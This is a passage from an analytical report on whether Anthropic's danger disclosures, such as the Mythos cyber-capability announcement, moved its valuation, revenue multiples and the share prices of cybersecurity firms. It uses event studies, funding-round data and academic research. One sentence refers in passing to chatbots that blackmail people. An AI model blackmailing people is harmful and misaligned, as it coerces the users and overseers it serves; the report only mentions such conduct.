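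The May funding announcement also came with other news. Fortune (2026) reported the funding together with a new model, Claude Opus 4.8, and a promise to release Mythos widely within weeks.

### The seventeen days

The price of Anthropic's February round was reported before Amodei's essay appeared, although The New Republic judged the short gap between the essay and the round "not coincidental". On 7 January, 19 days before the essay, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Raising $10 Billion at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that Coatue, an investment firm, and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, planned to lead a round at $350 billion pre-money. The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic had signed a term sheet at that valuation, according to Fintech News. The round closed with $30 billion of investment at a headline valuation of $380 billion, which is the earlier $350 billion plus the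 new cash, so the essay did not raise the price.

The essay could still have affected the size of the round, which grew from a planned $10 billion to $30 billion. More investors may have wanted to join at the fixed price after reading it. But the round had already passed its target by 27 January, the day after the essay was published, according to a CNBC report repeated in Fintool's *Anthropic Closes $10-15B Funding Round at $350B Valuation* (2026), and investors are unlikely to have decided to invest billions of dollars overnight. Microsoft and Nvidia had also announced plans in November to invest up to $15 billion between them. The final $30 billion included part of that money, though Anthropic did not say how much.

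A gap of seventeen days between a warning and a funding round could easily arise by chance. If a company issued warnings at random, once a month on average, the probability of at least one in the seventeen days before a funding round would be about 43 percent. At two a month, it would be about 68 percent.

The New Republic also paired two reports from the same day. Axios reported that Anthropic had published a research agenda warning of an "intelligence explosion", and the Financial Times reported that the company hoped to raise tens of billions of dollars more and was aiming for a valuation of $1 trillion. This pairing is weaker still, because the fundraising plans must have existed before the Financial Times reported them.

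Amodei could still have written with investors in mind, since he knew in January that Anthropic was raising money. Years of warnings may also have convinced investors, long before the talks began, that AI would become enormously important. Neither possibility would show up as a change in price after a particular date.

The Mythos launch supports the critics better, because the developer's valuation rose after the disclosure. The last official valuation before the launch was $350 billion pre-money. Offers at $800 billion became public eight days after the launch, and the next round closed at $900 billion pre-money.

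### Valuation and revenue

One way to look for a separate effect is to divide the valuation by the company's annualised revenue. If *V* is the valuation, *A* the annualised revenue and *m* the revenue multiple, then

*V* = *A* × *m*

A company's valuation can rise because it sells more, because investors pay more for each dollar of sales, or both. If the Mythos warning made investors more eager to invest in Anthropic without changing its sales, *m*, the ratio of valuation to sales, should have risen.

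Multiplying the quarterly figures shown to investors by four gives annualised revenue of $19.2 billion for the first quarter and $43.6 billion for the second. The February valuation was therefore 19.8 times revenue and the May valuation 22.1 times. Between the two rounds, the valuation rose by a factor of 2.54, with revenue rising by a factor of 2.27 and the ratio of valuation to revenue by a factor of 1.12. The second-quarter figure was a forecast that proved too low. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports actual second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion from the amended prospectus. Fortune (2026) gives first-quarter revenue more exactly as $4.73 billion. With those numbers, the ratio rose by only 4 percent.

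Anthropic reported annualised revenue of $14 billion when it announced its February round (Anthropic, 2026) and $47 billion when it announced its May round (Anthropic, 2026). On those figures, its valuation fell as a multiple of revenue between the two rounds.

| Revenue used | Multiple at $380 billion | Multiple at $965 billion | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter $4.8 billion, second quarter forecast $10.9 billion, each times four | 19.8 | 22.1 | Up 12% |
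| First quarter $4.73 billion, second quarter actual $11.6 billion, each times four | 20.1 | 20.8 | Up 4% |
| Company's figure at each announcement: $14 billion and $47 billion | 27.1 | 20.5 | Down 24% |
| Company's figure at the end of the previous quarter: $9 billion and $30 billion | 42.2 | 32.2 | Down 24% |

Sales were growing so quickly that the ratio of valuation to revenue depends heavily on the month chosen. In February the company was selling at a rate of $14 billion a year, but annualised sales for the whole first quarter were nearly $19 billion because March was much stronger. By May the company's own annualised figure almost matched the one based on quarterly sales. By August annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026), and the May valuation was less than 15 times that.

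None of the four calculations shows the large jump in the multiple that a wave of excitement about Mythos would have produced. But the results range from a fall of 24 percent to a rise of 12 percent, so they don't rule out a smaller effect, such as one of 10 percent, which would be worth almost $100 billion. Nobody knows how the multiple would have changed without the disclosure, either. Multiples often fall as companies grow larger, because investors expect growth to slow, so if the multiple stayed steady, something may have been holding it up. But Anthropic's revenue growth had sped up, which would raise the multiple even without Mythos.

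The publicity could also have raised the valuation through sales without changing the multiple. If customers drawn in by the publicity accounted for $3.6 billion of the $43.6 billion, those sales would have added about $80 billion to the valuation at a multiple of 22.1, and the calculation would count all of it as ordinary growth. The publicity cannot explain the rise in annualised revenue from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion by the end of March, because that came before the Mythos launch. Funding rounds cannot show whether warnings brought in any of the later buyers of Claude.

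### OpenAI, xAI and SSI

OpenAI completed a $122 billion round in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. In *Anthropic*, an analyst note for the data firm PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) estimated OpenAI's annualised revenue at $25 billion to $33 billion, so the round valued the company at 26 to 34 times revenue. Rolfes put Anthropic's multiple at 20.5. If disclosing dangers made investors pay more for each dollar of sales, Anthropic, which discloses more, should have had the higher multiple. Its sales were also growing at a pace Rolfes considered unprecedented for a company of its size, which should have raised its multiple further.

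xAI, the maker of the Grok models, is a comparison with a developer that says less about the dangers of its models than Anthropic does. Rolfes put its multiple at 78, but the valuation came from its merger with SpaceX and not from negotiations with outside investors, and its revenue was only about $3.2 billion. SSI (Safe Superintelligence) had a valuation of $32 billion with no revenue at all, and therefore no model on sale to issue warnings about. Three companies are too few to show that disclosure lowers valuations. They do show that investors will pay very high prices for an AI developer that publishes few warnings or none.

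### What investors said they were buying

Anthropic's two announcements include statements from six investors. In February, Philippe Laffont of Coatue praised the company's focus on coding and on tools for large businesses, and Choo Yong Cheen of GIC credited it with a new standard for "safety, performance, and scale". In its own press release, GIC (2026) listed a focus on safety alongside Anthropic's links with cloud providers and its uses in business. These statements give some support to the idea that investors reward a reputation for responsibility, although safety was one reason among several.

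By May, the investors' statements no longer mentioned safety. The four lead investors talked about adoption by large organisations, the pace of technical progress, the quality of Anthropic's staff, and what Claude learns about how businesses work. None mentioned danger or Mythos, which had launched seven weeks earlier. But press-release quotations are meant to flatter the company, and an investor who admired a model's hacking ability might well have called it technological progress, which Marc Stad of the investment firm Dragoneer mentioned in general terms.

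Reporters gave similar reasons. Mascarenhas and colleagues wrote that strong revenue growth, particularly in sales to large businesses, had impressed investors. The Next Web attributed the rush to invest to both revenue and Mythos, which is the clearest support in the press for the critics' view. It mentioned the meetings that Mythos had prompted among officials, technology executives and bankers, but put more emphasis on the computing power the model needed. That need explains why Anthropic wanted more money after resisting earlier offers, but not why investors would pay a higher price.

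Rolfes's valuation suggests a more plausible way for a warning to affect the price. By his calculation, $965 billion makes sense only if Anthropic's revenue reaches $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, at least seven times its level in May 2026. His central estimate of the company's value was lower, at $550 billion to $875 billion. An investor who pays the full price must believe that AI will become extraordinarily useful. A report that a model can find thousands of unknown software flaws could strengthen that belief, though the investor would be responding to the model's ability rather than to the warning.

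Some evidence suggests that Anthropic did not expect investors to like the warnings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged that the prospectus played down the danger "quite a lot" and tried to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. A prospectus carries legal liability, so the company may have been bolder in private meetings. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that investors could also value the shares lower because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh the long-term benefit of humanity against the interests of its shareholders.

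### Trading in unlisted shares

Employees and early investors sometimes sell shares in a private company through brokers and online platforms, at prices that imply a valuation for the whole company. Because these sales happen between funding rounds, they should be a better guide than the rounds to how buyers reacted to Mythos.

On 1 April, after the leak but before the launch, buyers were bidding for Anthropic shares at a valuation of about $600 billion, according to Bloomberg figures repeated by Claw Times. On 23 April, the trading platform Forge Global valued the company at around $1 trillion, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic reportedly hits $1 trillion implied valuation on secondary markets* (2026). A broker told Business Insider that a price of $960 billion would have been "unthinkable" a month earlier.

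A revenue announcement alone could account for almost all of the rise of about two-thirds within weeks of the launch, so the rise is weaker evidence for the demand claim than its size suggests. Early in April, Anthropic announced that its annualised revenue had reached $30 billion, up from an earlier figure of $19 billion. The $600 billion price was about 32 times the earlier revenue figure, and the $1 trillion price was about 33 times the new one. The close match may be partly luck, because some buyers probably had better information than the published figures and the two prices come from different sources.

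OpenAI's price also rose in those three weeks, from bids at about $765 billion to $880 billion on Forge. But investors preferred Anthropic well before the launch. Holders of about $600 million of OpenAI shares could not find buyers, while other investors had $2 billion ready for Anthropic, according to Oninvest's *Investors lost interest in OpenAI shares on the secondary market*, published on 2 April. In September 2026, Javier Avalos, head of the private-markets platform Caplight, told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic had been the most sought-after name in this market for about a year. That would date its popularity to the autumn of 2025, before the essay and Mythos.

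The prices are unreliable. In mid-April, Caplight valued Anthropic at $688 billion, according to The American Bazaar, while venture capital firms were offering to invest at a valuation of $800 billion. Later that month, Google agreed to invest $10 billion at a valuation of $350 billion, according to a TechCrunch report repeated by The Deep Feed (2026). Shares were so scarce that some buyers offered their homes as collateral. In late April, Anthropic gave investors 48 hours to say how much they wanted to invest. Garfinkle (2026) found that people then wired hundreds of thousands of dollars to brokers without checking that the shares existed.

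The size of the secondary market is uncertain. In *Q2 2026 US VC Secondary Market Watch*, Zheng and Wilkins (2026) estimated that direct sales of shares in venture-backed American companies came to between $90.3 billion and $123.9 billion over a year, and they kept the range wide because of OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's shares had no public market before the flotation, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so there was no daily exchange price to compare with the dates of its disclosures.

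## What share-price studies measure, and what they find across many AI announcements

Shares on a public exchange trade all day, so a researcher can compare the price just before an announcement with the price just after it. Because the share might have moved anyway, an event study estimates how it would have moved without the news and counts only the rest as a reaction. Lawyers and economists use the method in lawsuits over misleading company statements, and several groups have applied it to AI.

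### How an event study works

Researchers start by fixing the day on which investors learned the news, or the next trading day if the exchange was closed. They then look back at an earlier period to see how the share normally moves with the market. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), which measured how Anthropic's announcements affected other companies, used the period from 120 to 20 trading days before each event. A straight line fitted to the daily returns gives

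expected return = *a* + *b* × market return

Here *a* is the share's typical return on a day when the market does not move, and *b* is how many percentage points the share moves for each point the market moves. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected return. Researchers add up the abnormal returns over a few days, often including the day before the announcement in case the news leaked early.

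Suppose a company has an *a* of 0.05 percent and a *b* of 1.2, and announces a new product in a week when the market is unsettled.

| Day | Market return | Expected share return | Actual share return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day before | +0.50% | +0.65% | +1.00% | +0.35% |
| Announcement | −1.00% | −1.15% | +2.50% | +3.65% |
| Day after | +0.20% | +0.29% | +0.40% | +0.11% |
| Total | | | | +4.11% |

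Whether 4.11 percent is a large reaction depends on how much the share price usually varies. If its abnormal return typically varies by 2 percent a day, the usual variation over three days is 2 × √3, or about 3.5 percent, because random daily moves partly cancel. The reaction is only 1.2 times that, and researchers normally want about twice. Without any announcement, this share would make a three-day move of at least 4.11 percent, up or down, about a quarter of the time, so the rise may not be due to the announcement.

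Most studies deal with this by averaging many events. If 25 similar announcements on different dates had an average reaction of 4.11 percent, the usual variation of the average would be only 3.5 ÷ √25, or 0.7 percent, and the result would be very hard to attribute to chance. Averaging does not help with a single famous case. The look-back period also rules out very new shares such as Anthropic's, which listed on 19 November 2026 and do not yet have 100 days of trading.

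### Where the method fails with AI news

An event study removes market-wide movements from a company's share price, but not the effects of other news about the company. When two announcements come a few days apart, researchers can sometimes estimate their effects separately. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) studied AI releases whose event windows overlapped, and estimated the effect of each day by assuming that the effects of different releases add up. This works only because the windows overlap partially. A system card and its model share exactly the same window, so no calculation on the share price can separate the reactions to them.

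Leaks cause a different problem, because if investors hear the news early, the price moves before the window opens and the measured reaction is too small. A prediction market on the release week of OpenAI's GPT-5 began to move on 3 August 2025, four days before the launch. Mythos leaked eleven days before its launch, and cybersecurity shares had already fallen by launch day. A longer window would catch the early movement, but it would also include more unrelated price movements. Björkegren used 31 trading days, with 15 on each side of the release. Ordinary variation in the invented share over 31 days is about 11 percent, so a 4 percent reaction could not be distinguished from it.

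The benchmark may also react to the news. *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen, 2026), by three employees of the economics consultancy Brattle, illustrates this with two chipmakers. In July 2020 Intel disclosed long delays to its next generation of chips. Its shares fell sharply, and those of its rival AMD rose because investors expected AMD to gain customers. AMD's rise would have pushed up an industry index that included it, making Intel's expected return too high and its loss look worse than it was. The same effect can make a gain look smaller than it was. When US regulators approved an Alzheimer's drug from Biogen in June 2021, shares in Eli Lilly also rose because it was developing a similar drug, so part of Biogen's gain would have looked like a good day for the whole industry.

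In the invented example, suppose the market fell by 1 percent on the day of the announcement only because the announcement hurt the company's rivals. Without the news, the market would have been flat and the expected return would have been 0.05 percent. Measured against that expected return, the abnormal return would be 2.45 percent instead of 3.65 percent.

AI news is especially prone to this because it affects many companies at once. In early February 2026 Anthropic introduced a tool for legal work, and shares in Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer, which sell legal information, fell. Johannesson and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation without the affected rivals, with a different index or with the broad market alone, and looking at price movements within the day. If the result changes a lot between versions, it reflects the choice of benchmark as much as the news.

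### Releases of new models

The broadest evidence on releases comes from *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026). It uses records from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models, covering 380 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) between January 2024 and April 2026. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski built an index of AI use from the weekly growth in tokens, spending and users. They then sorted American shares into five groups by how closely each had followed the index over the previous 13 weeks, after allowing for the market. The group that followed AI use most closely earned 0.604 percentage points a week more than the group that followed it least.

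For the event study, the researchers collected 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which they call frontier providers, and 36 releases by other developers. The first group of shares beat the last by 1.7 percent from the day of a frontier release to five trading days later. After adjustment for other known influences on returns, such as company size and recent momentum, the gap was 0.9 percent, with weaker evidence (significant at the 10 percent level instead of 1 percent). They describe the response to the other 36 releases as more muted.

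The researchers also measured the gap starting five days before each release. It reached about 3.5 percent for frontier releases and about 2 percent for the others. If 1.7 points of the 3.5 came after the release, about half came before it. Early word of the release could explain this, but developers may also tend to launch models when enthusiasm for AI is already high. The gap between the two groups of shares did not depend on releases alone, because it was still 34.3 basis points per week when the researchers excluded every week with a frontier release.

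These figures show that investors react when a leading company releases a model, but they don't show what happens to the company that releases it. The shares most closely tied to AI use include the advertising software firm AppLovin, the disk maker Western Digital and the travel site Expedia, and those tied to it most negatively include Moderna and Estée Lauder. The study also doesn't distinguish releases with a frightening system card from those with a bland card or none, so any reaction to danger is mixed into the 1.7 percent with everything else.

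*AI Agents in Financial Markets* looked at a much smaller set of events, all concerning Anthropic. In early 2026 the company promoted Claude as a way to modernise old business software, including programs in COBOL, a language from 1959 that many banks still use. The paper followed 31 companies: eight that earn money from maintaining or replacing such systems; 16 banks, insurers and payment firms that rely on them; and seven software and cloud companies used as the benchmark. Over three days around 24 February, average abnormal returns were −6.39 percent for the maintenance firms and −2.61 percent for the financial firms.

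Those results depend heavily on the choice of days. Without 23 February, the day before the official event date, the maintenance firms' loss shrinks to 0.92 percent and the financial firms show a small gain. About 5.5 of the 6.39 percentage points therefore came on the 23rd, when CNBC covered the story. The paper treats that coverage as part of the same shock, which is reasonable, but dating the news to the 24th and using a strict two-day window would have shown almost no effect. The benchmark is also doubtful because the news evidently affected it too. Its seven companies include Microsoft, which had announced plans to invest in Anthropic, and trading in their shares rose about as much above normal as trading in the maintenance firms' shares (0.70 against 0.73 on the paper's logarithmic scale). The paper calls its results exploratory.

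Even if the fall is genuine, it followed a sales pitch in which Anthropic told customers that Claude could do useful work, and the shares that fell belonged to companies that charge for the same work. They fell without any warning about danger, which is a reason to be careful when interpreting a similar fall after a capability finding.

Researchers have also looked for fear of AI in government bond yields. In theory, if investors thought that AI would soon bring either enormous wealth or human extinction, they would have less reason to save, and long-term interest rates would rise. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi had earlier found the opposite: long-term US yields fell around the release of leading models. Björkegren repeated the analysis with 47 releases from late 2022 to 2025. Yields fell by about 10 basis points around the 24 closed models, which only their makers can run or modify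 freely, and rose by about 10 basis points around the 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. Across all 47 releases, the effect was close to zero.

The rise in yields does not show that investors fear open-weight models, whose safeguards critics say users can strip out. In the theory, rates would rise whether investors expected AI to turn out extremely well or catastrophically. Open models may also lead companies to borrow more to build their own systems. The response did not differ meaningfully with a model's measured performance, although one would expect it to if investors were worried about powerful models in particular. There were a few hints in share prices that American technology companies did worse around open releases, but Björkegren found the share-price data too noisy to support a conclusion.

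### Companies that announce AI projects, and companies whose AI fails

Investors do not automatically reward companies for mentioning AI. *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?* (Keil, Martin and Schiereck, 2026) examined 526 announcements made between 2015 and 2024 by members of the STOXX Europe 600, an index of large and medium-sized European companies. The average abnormal return over three days was −0.176 percent, a loss of €17.6 million for a company worth €10 billion. That is far too small to notice in one company's share price on a single day, and it was detectable only because the study covered hundreds of announcements.

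The average share-price reaction was less negative when the company named a specific technology, worked with an AI specialist, or made its announcement after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. References to European rules such as the AI Act made no significant difference. This is slight evidence against the idea that investors reward companies for appearing responsible, although complying with a law is a much weaker signal than publishing one's own faults. The companies were also buyers of AI, and their investors were probably asking whether the money was well spent.

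The evidence on actual AI failures is more consistent. *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that they reduced the companies' value. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reported an average abnormal loss of 21.04 percent after AI incidents at five American financial firms, and a loss of 0.13 percent over three days for the industry. The larger figure should not be taken as typical, because with five firms, four losses of 5 percent and one of 85 percent would produce about the same average.

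A danger disclosure usually describes a test or a risk rather than a failure that has hurt customers, but one finding connects the two. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Tianqi Jiang and colleagues showing that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed the relevant risk. If that holds for AI developers, publishing bad news early would limit a later fall in the share price without raising the price on the day of the disclosure. However, the disclosure itself may not be the cause. Investors in companies that write about AI risks may already know that those companies depend on AI, and so would be less surprised by an incident whatever the filings contained.

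### Whether investors demand a reward for bearing AI risk

Event studies measure how far a price moves when news arrives. Other studies test whether shares exposed to a danger earn more over the following months. Investors will pay less for shares that tend to do badly in bad times, and the lower price means a higher return later for those who hold them. Economists say the market prices a risk when shares exposed to it earn this extra return. The extra return should appear only for dangers that affect many companies together. An accident at one company can sharply lower its share price, but it barely affects an investor who holds shares in a thousand companies, so that investor needs no reward for the risk.

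Shen ran such a test on the 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles described earlier. Four categories had enough coverage to make a daily measure of news: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. For each category, Shen predicted the amount of news each day from the amount the day before, and treated the difference between the actual and predicted amounts as a surprise. Shen then measured how strongly each share had responded to these surprises, usually over the previous three months, and sorted the shares into five groups from least to most responsive.

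Only the misinformation measure gave reliable results. From April 2017 to December 2025, the most responsive shares earned 0.49 to 0.57 percent a month more than the least responsive, after adjustment for the usual influences on returns. This adjusted difference, which economists call alpha, amounts to 6 or 7 percent a year. Without the adjustment, the difference was 0.43 percent a month and could have been due to chance. Shen also ran a separate test comparing individual shares each month, and the misinformation effect was positive and significant in all 30 versions.

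The malicious-use measure, which covers subjects such as military AI, political manipulation and attempts to break models' safeguards, did not pass. Of the 75 alphas Shen calculated for it with different settings, five were significant at the 10 percent level. Chance alone would produce seven or eight if the calculations were independent, which they are not. The same calculations produced 24 significant alphas for misinformation and none for the other two measures. Shen had no measure to test for unsafe and failing AI systems, the category that received no weight, but had predicted that technical failures would be too confined to particular systems and users to affect shares in general.

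Even the result for misinformation has little to do with dangerous models. Shen built the measure from part of one topic, mostly about elections, government and the regulation of AI. The measure peaked on news such as the passage of the EU's AI Act and the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 agreement between governments on AI safety. Shen therefore interprets it as a gauge of how clear AI policy is. The link to returns existed before ChatGPT, when few investors were thinking about chatbots that blackmail people. The articles end in December 2025, so the study could not include any reaction to Mythos.

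Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, reach a different conclusion about some of the dangers. They grouped American companies by ESG score, which rates environmental, social and governance conduct, and left out technology firms to study companies that use AI. In the roughly two weeks around the release of ChatGPT, the lowest-scoring fifth had abnormal returns of −2.9 percent and the highest-scoring fifth +1.0 percent. The difference was larger among companies more exposed to AI, and came mainly from the social part of the score, especially the rating for data privacy and security. The price of options that insure against a steep fall in the share price also rose more for the low scorers. Analysts did not change their profit forecasts differently for the two groups, which suggests that investors became more nervous about the low scorers without expecting them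 to earn less.

A simplified version of their model shows how danger can lower a share price:

value = (normal profit − chance of an accident × cost of an accident) ÷ (required return + extra return for accident risk)

Suppose a company normally makes a profit of 100 a year, has a 1 percent chance each year of an accident that costs 500, and has investors who require an 8 percent return. It is worth (100 − 5) ÷ 0.08, or about 1,188. If news doubles the chance of an accident and leads investors to require 8.5 percent, the value falls to (100 − 10) ÷ 0.085, or about 1,059, a loss of 11 percent.

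In the model, however, using more AI raises both profits and the chance of an accident. If the same news also persuaded investors that AI would lift profits from 100 to 110, the value would be about 1,176, almost where it started. An event study would measure a reaction of −1 percent, which could be misread as indifference, although investors had taken both the danger and the ability seriously. If the expected rise in profits were slightly larger, the share price would go up, and a critic would count it as a case in which fear sells. The share price alone cannot show whether investors ignored a capability finding or were equally frightened and excited by it.

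The date weakens the ChatGPT result. On 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released it, the chairman of the Federal Reserve signalled smaller rises in interest rates and the American stock market jumped by about 3 percent, which may have affected low- and high-scoring companies differently. Ceccarelli and Wang reduce this problem by controlling for industry and company characteristics and testing a second event, the sudden dismissal of Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive on 17 November 2023. The dismissal did not coincide with a new model, and press reports linked it to disputes about safety. Low-scoring companies again did worse than high-scoring ones, mainly among companies with high exposure to AI.

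This second test comes closer than the other studies to separating news about safety from news about ability, but the event it examines was not a danger disclosure. OpenAI's board said it removed Altman for a lack of candour and did not report anything a model had done. The company's future was also in doubt for several days until Altman returned. The shares in the test belonged to companies that might use AI badly, so the result doesn't show whether a developer gains or loses by warning people.

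### What it would take to isolate a danger disclosure

Investors do respond to capable new models, but none of these researchers has shown that share prices generally respond to news of danger, or compared releases that carried an alarming disclosure with similar releases that did not. The 29 frontier releases listed by Borri and colleagues look like a natural place to start such a comparison. Someone could read the card for each release, mark those with alarming findings and compare how share prices responded to the two groups.

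Twenty-nine releases are probably too few to show whether alarming cards change the share-price reaction. The average reaction of 1.7 percent was statistically significant at the 1 percent level, so its standard error was at most about 0.66 points. If it was that large, and 15 releases had alarming cards and 14 did not, the two groups' reactions would have to differ by about 2.6 points to be statistically significant, which is more than the average reaction itself. A modest effect of danger news, in either direction, would go undetected. Stronger models would also tend to have the more alarming cards, so even a significant difference might be due to the models' ability rather than the danger news.

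Few listed companies also report dangers in their own AI. Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 recorded incidents involving AI and matched them to companies' filings with the US securities regulator. Of these incidents, 6,771 involved no company registered with the regulator. The researchers could compare 1,901 incidents with filings from before and after, and companies had reported fewer than 2 percent of those. OpenAI, which had not listed its shares, was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet, Google's parent.

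Alphabet would be the obvious listed developer to study, but it is so large that even important AI news may barely move its share price. For a company worth $3 trillion, a disclosure that cost $6 billion would lower the share price by 0.2 percent, too little to distinguish from ordinary daily variation.

Anthropic's risk reports may eventually offer a cleaner test, now that the company has a daily share price. But at the planned pace, ten reports would take two and a half to five years to appear. Even if Anthropic's shares were as steady as the invented company's, researchers could detect an average reaction across ten reports only if it were larger than about 2 percent.

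## Cybersecurity company shares after reports of AI hacking ability

Anthropic had no listed shares when it announced what Mythos could do, but many cybersecurity companies did. They include CrowdStrike, whose software watches customers' computers for intruders, and Palo Alto Networks, best known for firewalls. Their shares fell several times in early 2026 after news from Anthropic. In May, exchange-traded funds that invest in the sector had record monthly gains. These funds hold shares in many companies and trade like a single share, so their prices give a quick measure of how the sector is doing.

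### From the February launch to the April lows

On 20 February Anthropic introduced Claude Code Security, a tool that looks for weaknesses in customers' code and suggests fixes. *Cybersecurity stocks drop after Anthropic debuts Claude Code Security* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) explains that older scanners compare code with a list of known mistakes, while Anthropic's tool traces how data moves through a program to find mistakes that nobody has listed. Anthropic announced no finding of danger with the launch. CrowdStrike shares closed down almost 8 percent and Cloudflare a little over 8 percent. Zscaler lost 5.5 percent and Palo Alto Networks 1.5 percent, according to a report carried by Webull.

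The selling continued on Monday 23 February. CrowdStrike fell another 9.8 percent, based on closing prices in Stoculator's *CrowdStrike Holdings, Inc. (CRWD) NASDAQ*. B2B News (2026) reported falls of 12 percent for Tenable and Netskope and 3 percent for Palo Alto Networks. Several outlets reported that CrowdStrike fell about 11 percent, probably because they took the figure before the market closed. CrowdStrike's shares had recovered their full two-day loss by 5 March.

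Cybersecurity shares fell again after Fortune reported on Thursday 26 March that Anthropic had left about 3,000 unpublished files open to the public, including a draft announcement of Claude Mythos. The draft described the model as "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities", and Anthropic considered those abilities dangerous. CrowdStrike fell 5.9 percent on Friday. Claw Times, citing CNBC, reported that Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler each fell about 6 percent, Okta more than 7 percent and Tenable 9 percent.

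Anthropic launched Mythos Preview on 7 April and named CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks among the companies that would use it to find and fix flaws, in a programme called Project Glasswing. CrowdStrike's shares rose 6.2 percent that day, then fell on 9 and 10 April.

| Closing return | CrowdStrike | Cybersecurity fund | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 February (Claude Code Security) | almost −8% | nearly −5% | +0.7% |
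| 27 March (Mythos leak) | −5.9% | −3.8% | −1.7% |
| 7 April (Mythos launch) | +6.2% | +1.7% | Up |
| 8 April | +0.8% | +0.6% | Up |
| 9 April | −7.5% | −3.9% | Up |
| 10 April | −4.0% | −3.7% | −0.1% |

The fund in the February row is the Global X Cybersecurity ETF. The other rows use closing prices from Stoculator's *First Trust Nasdaq Cybersecurity ETF (CIBR) NASDAQ*. *Nasdaq Clings to Gains; Major Indexes Mark Weekly Gains* (Horner, 2026) reports that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, ended a seven-day run of gains on 10 April, so the index rose on 7, 8 and 9 April.

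Cybersecurity shares rose for two days after Anthropic published its findings on the 7th, then fell. The First Trust fund gained 2.3 percent over a two-day window but lost 5.3 percent over a four-day window, so a study's result would depend on which it used. Journalists blamed Mythos for the fall on the 9th. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* lists closing losses that day including 11.4 percent for Zscaler, 8.6 percent for Cloudflare and 3.9 percent for Palo Alto Networks. But the broker BTIG had downgraded Zscaler that day, citing weak demand and possible competition. Investors may have needed two days to work out what Mythos meant, or they may have been reacting to something else.

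### CrowdStrike's abnormal return on 27 March

The leak's effect on share prices is the easiest of these to isolate, because the leak reached the public in one news story and Anthropic did not choose its timing. But investors had other worries on 27 March. The S&P 500 fell 1.67 percent, from 6,477.16 to 6,368.85, and the Associated Press's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 3/27/2026* (2026) attributed the bad week to the war in Iran and rising oil prices.

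CrowdStrike closed at $392.62 on the Thursday and $369.58 on the Friday, a loss of 5.87 percent. If the share would otherwise have moved exactly as the market did, then

abnormal return = −5.87% − (−1.67%) = −4.20%

This calculation blames the leak for everything else that hurt security companies that day. Using the First Trust fund as the benchmark instead gives

abnormal return = −5.87% − (−3.77%) = −2.10%

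Half of the effect disappears. The iShares cybersecurity fund fell further, by 4.5 percent according to CNBC, and measured against that fund, only about 1.4 percentage points of the effect remain, a third of the original.

A share can also be more volatile than its sector. Over the 13 trading days before the leak, CrowdStrike moved about 1.53 percentage points for each point the First Trust fund moved, and lost about 0.2 percent on days when the fund did not move. On that basis, its expected return for 27 March was −0.2% + 1.53 × (−3.77%), or −5.97 percent. Its actual return was about 0.1 percentage points higher, so this adjustment removes the estimated effect.

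| Benchmark for 27 March | Expected return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, moving one for one | −1.67% | −4.20% |
| First Trust fund, moving one for one | −3.77% | −2.10% |
| iShares fund, moving one for one | −4.5% | −1.4% |
| First Trust fund, adjusted for CrowdStrike's volatility | −5.97% | +0.10% |

The estimate of 1.53 is based on only thirteen days of data, which would fit any figure between about 0.6 and 2.5, so the last row is only an illustration. Ordinary variation weakens the other rows too. CrowdStrike's return typically differed by about 1.8 points from what the fund's movement would predict, so a gap of 2.1 points is unremarkable. According to Webull's *Why Is CrowdStrike Stock Falling Tuesday?*, the share lost 4.9 percent three days before the leak, on a day when software companies fell after reports that Amazon was developing an AI agent for sales work.

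The First Trust fund itself reacted to the Mythos leak, as AMD did to Intel's news, so comparing CrowdStrike with the fund shows only whether the leak hurt CrowdStrike more than its competitors, and there is little sign that it did. The fund did 2.1 points worse than the S&P 500 on 27 March. That is a better estimate of the leak's effect than CrowdStrike's loss of 5.9 percent, although it includes the effect of any other bad news for security companies.

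Even that effect disappeared within a week. From the close on 26 March to the close on 2 April, the First Trust fund and CrowdStrike each rose 1.66 percent, compared with 1.63 percent for the S&P 500. Unrelated good news for security companies may have offset a lasting loss, but investors more likely decided that they had overreacted to a draft that Anthropic had not yet published.

The launch did more damage to cybersecurity shares. In the week ending 10 April the S&P 500 rose 3.6 percent, according to Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 4/10/2026* (2026), while the First Trust fund fell 5.4 percent and CrowdStrike fell 5.0 percent. The sector therefore did about 9 percentage points worse than the market, and CrowdStrike did no worse than its sector.

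### Would AI replace the security companies?

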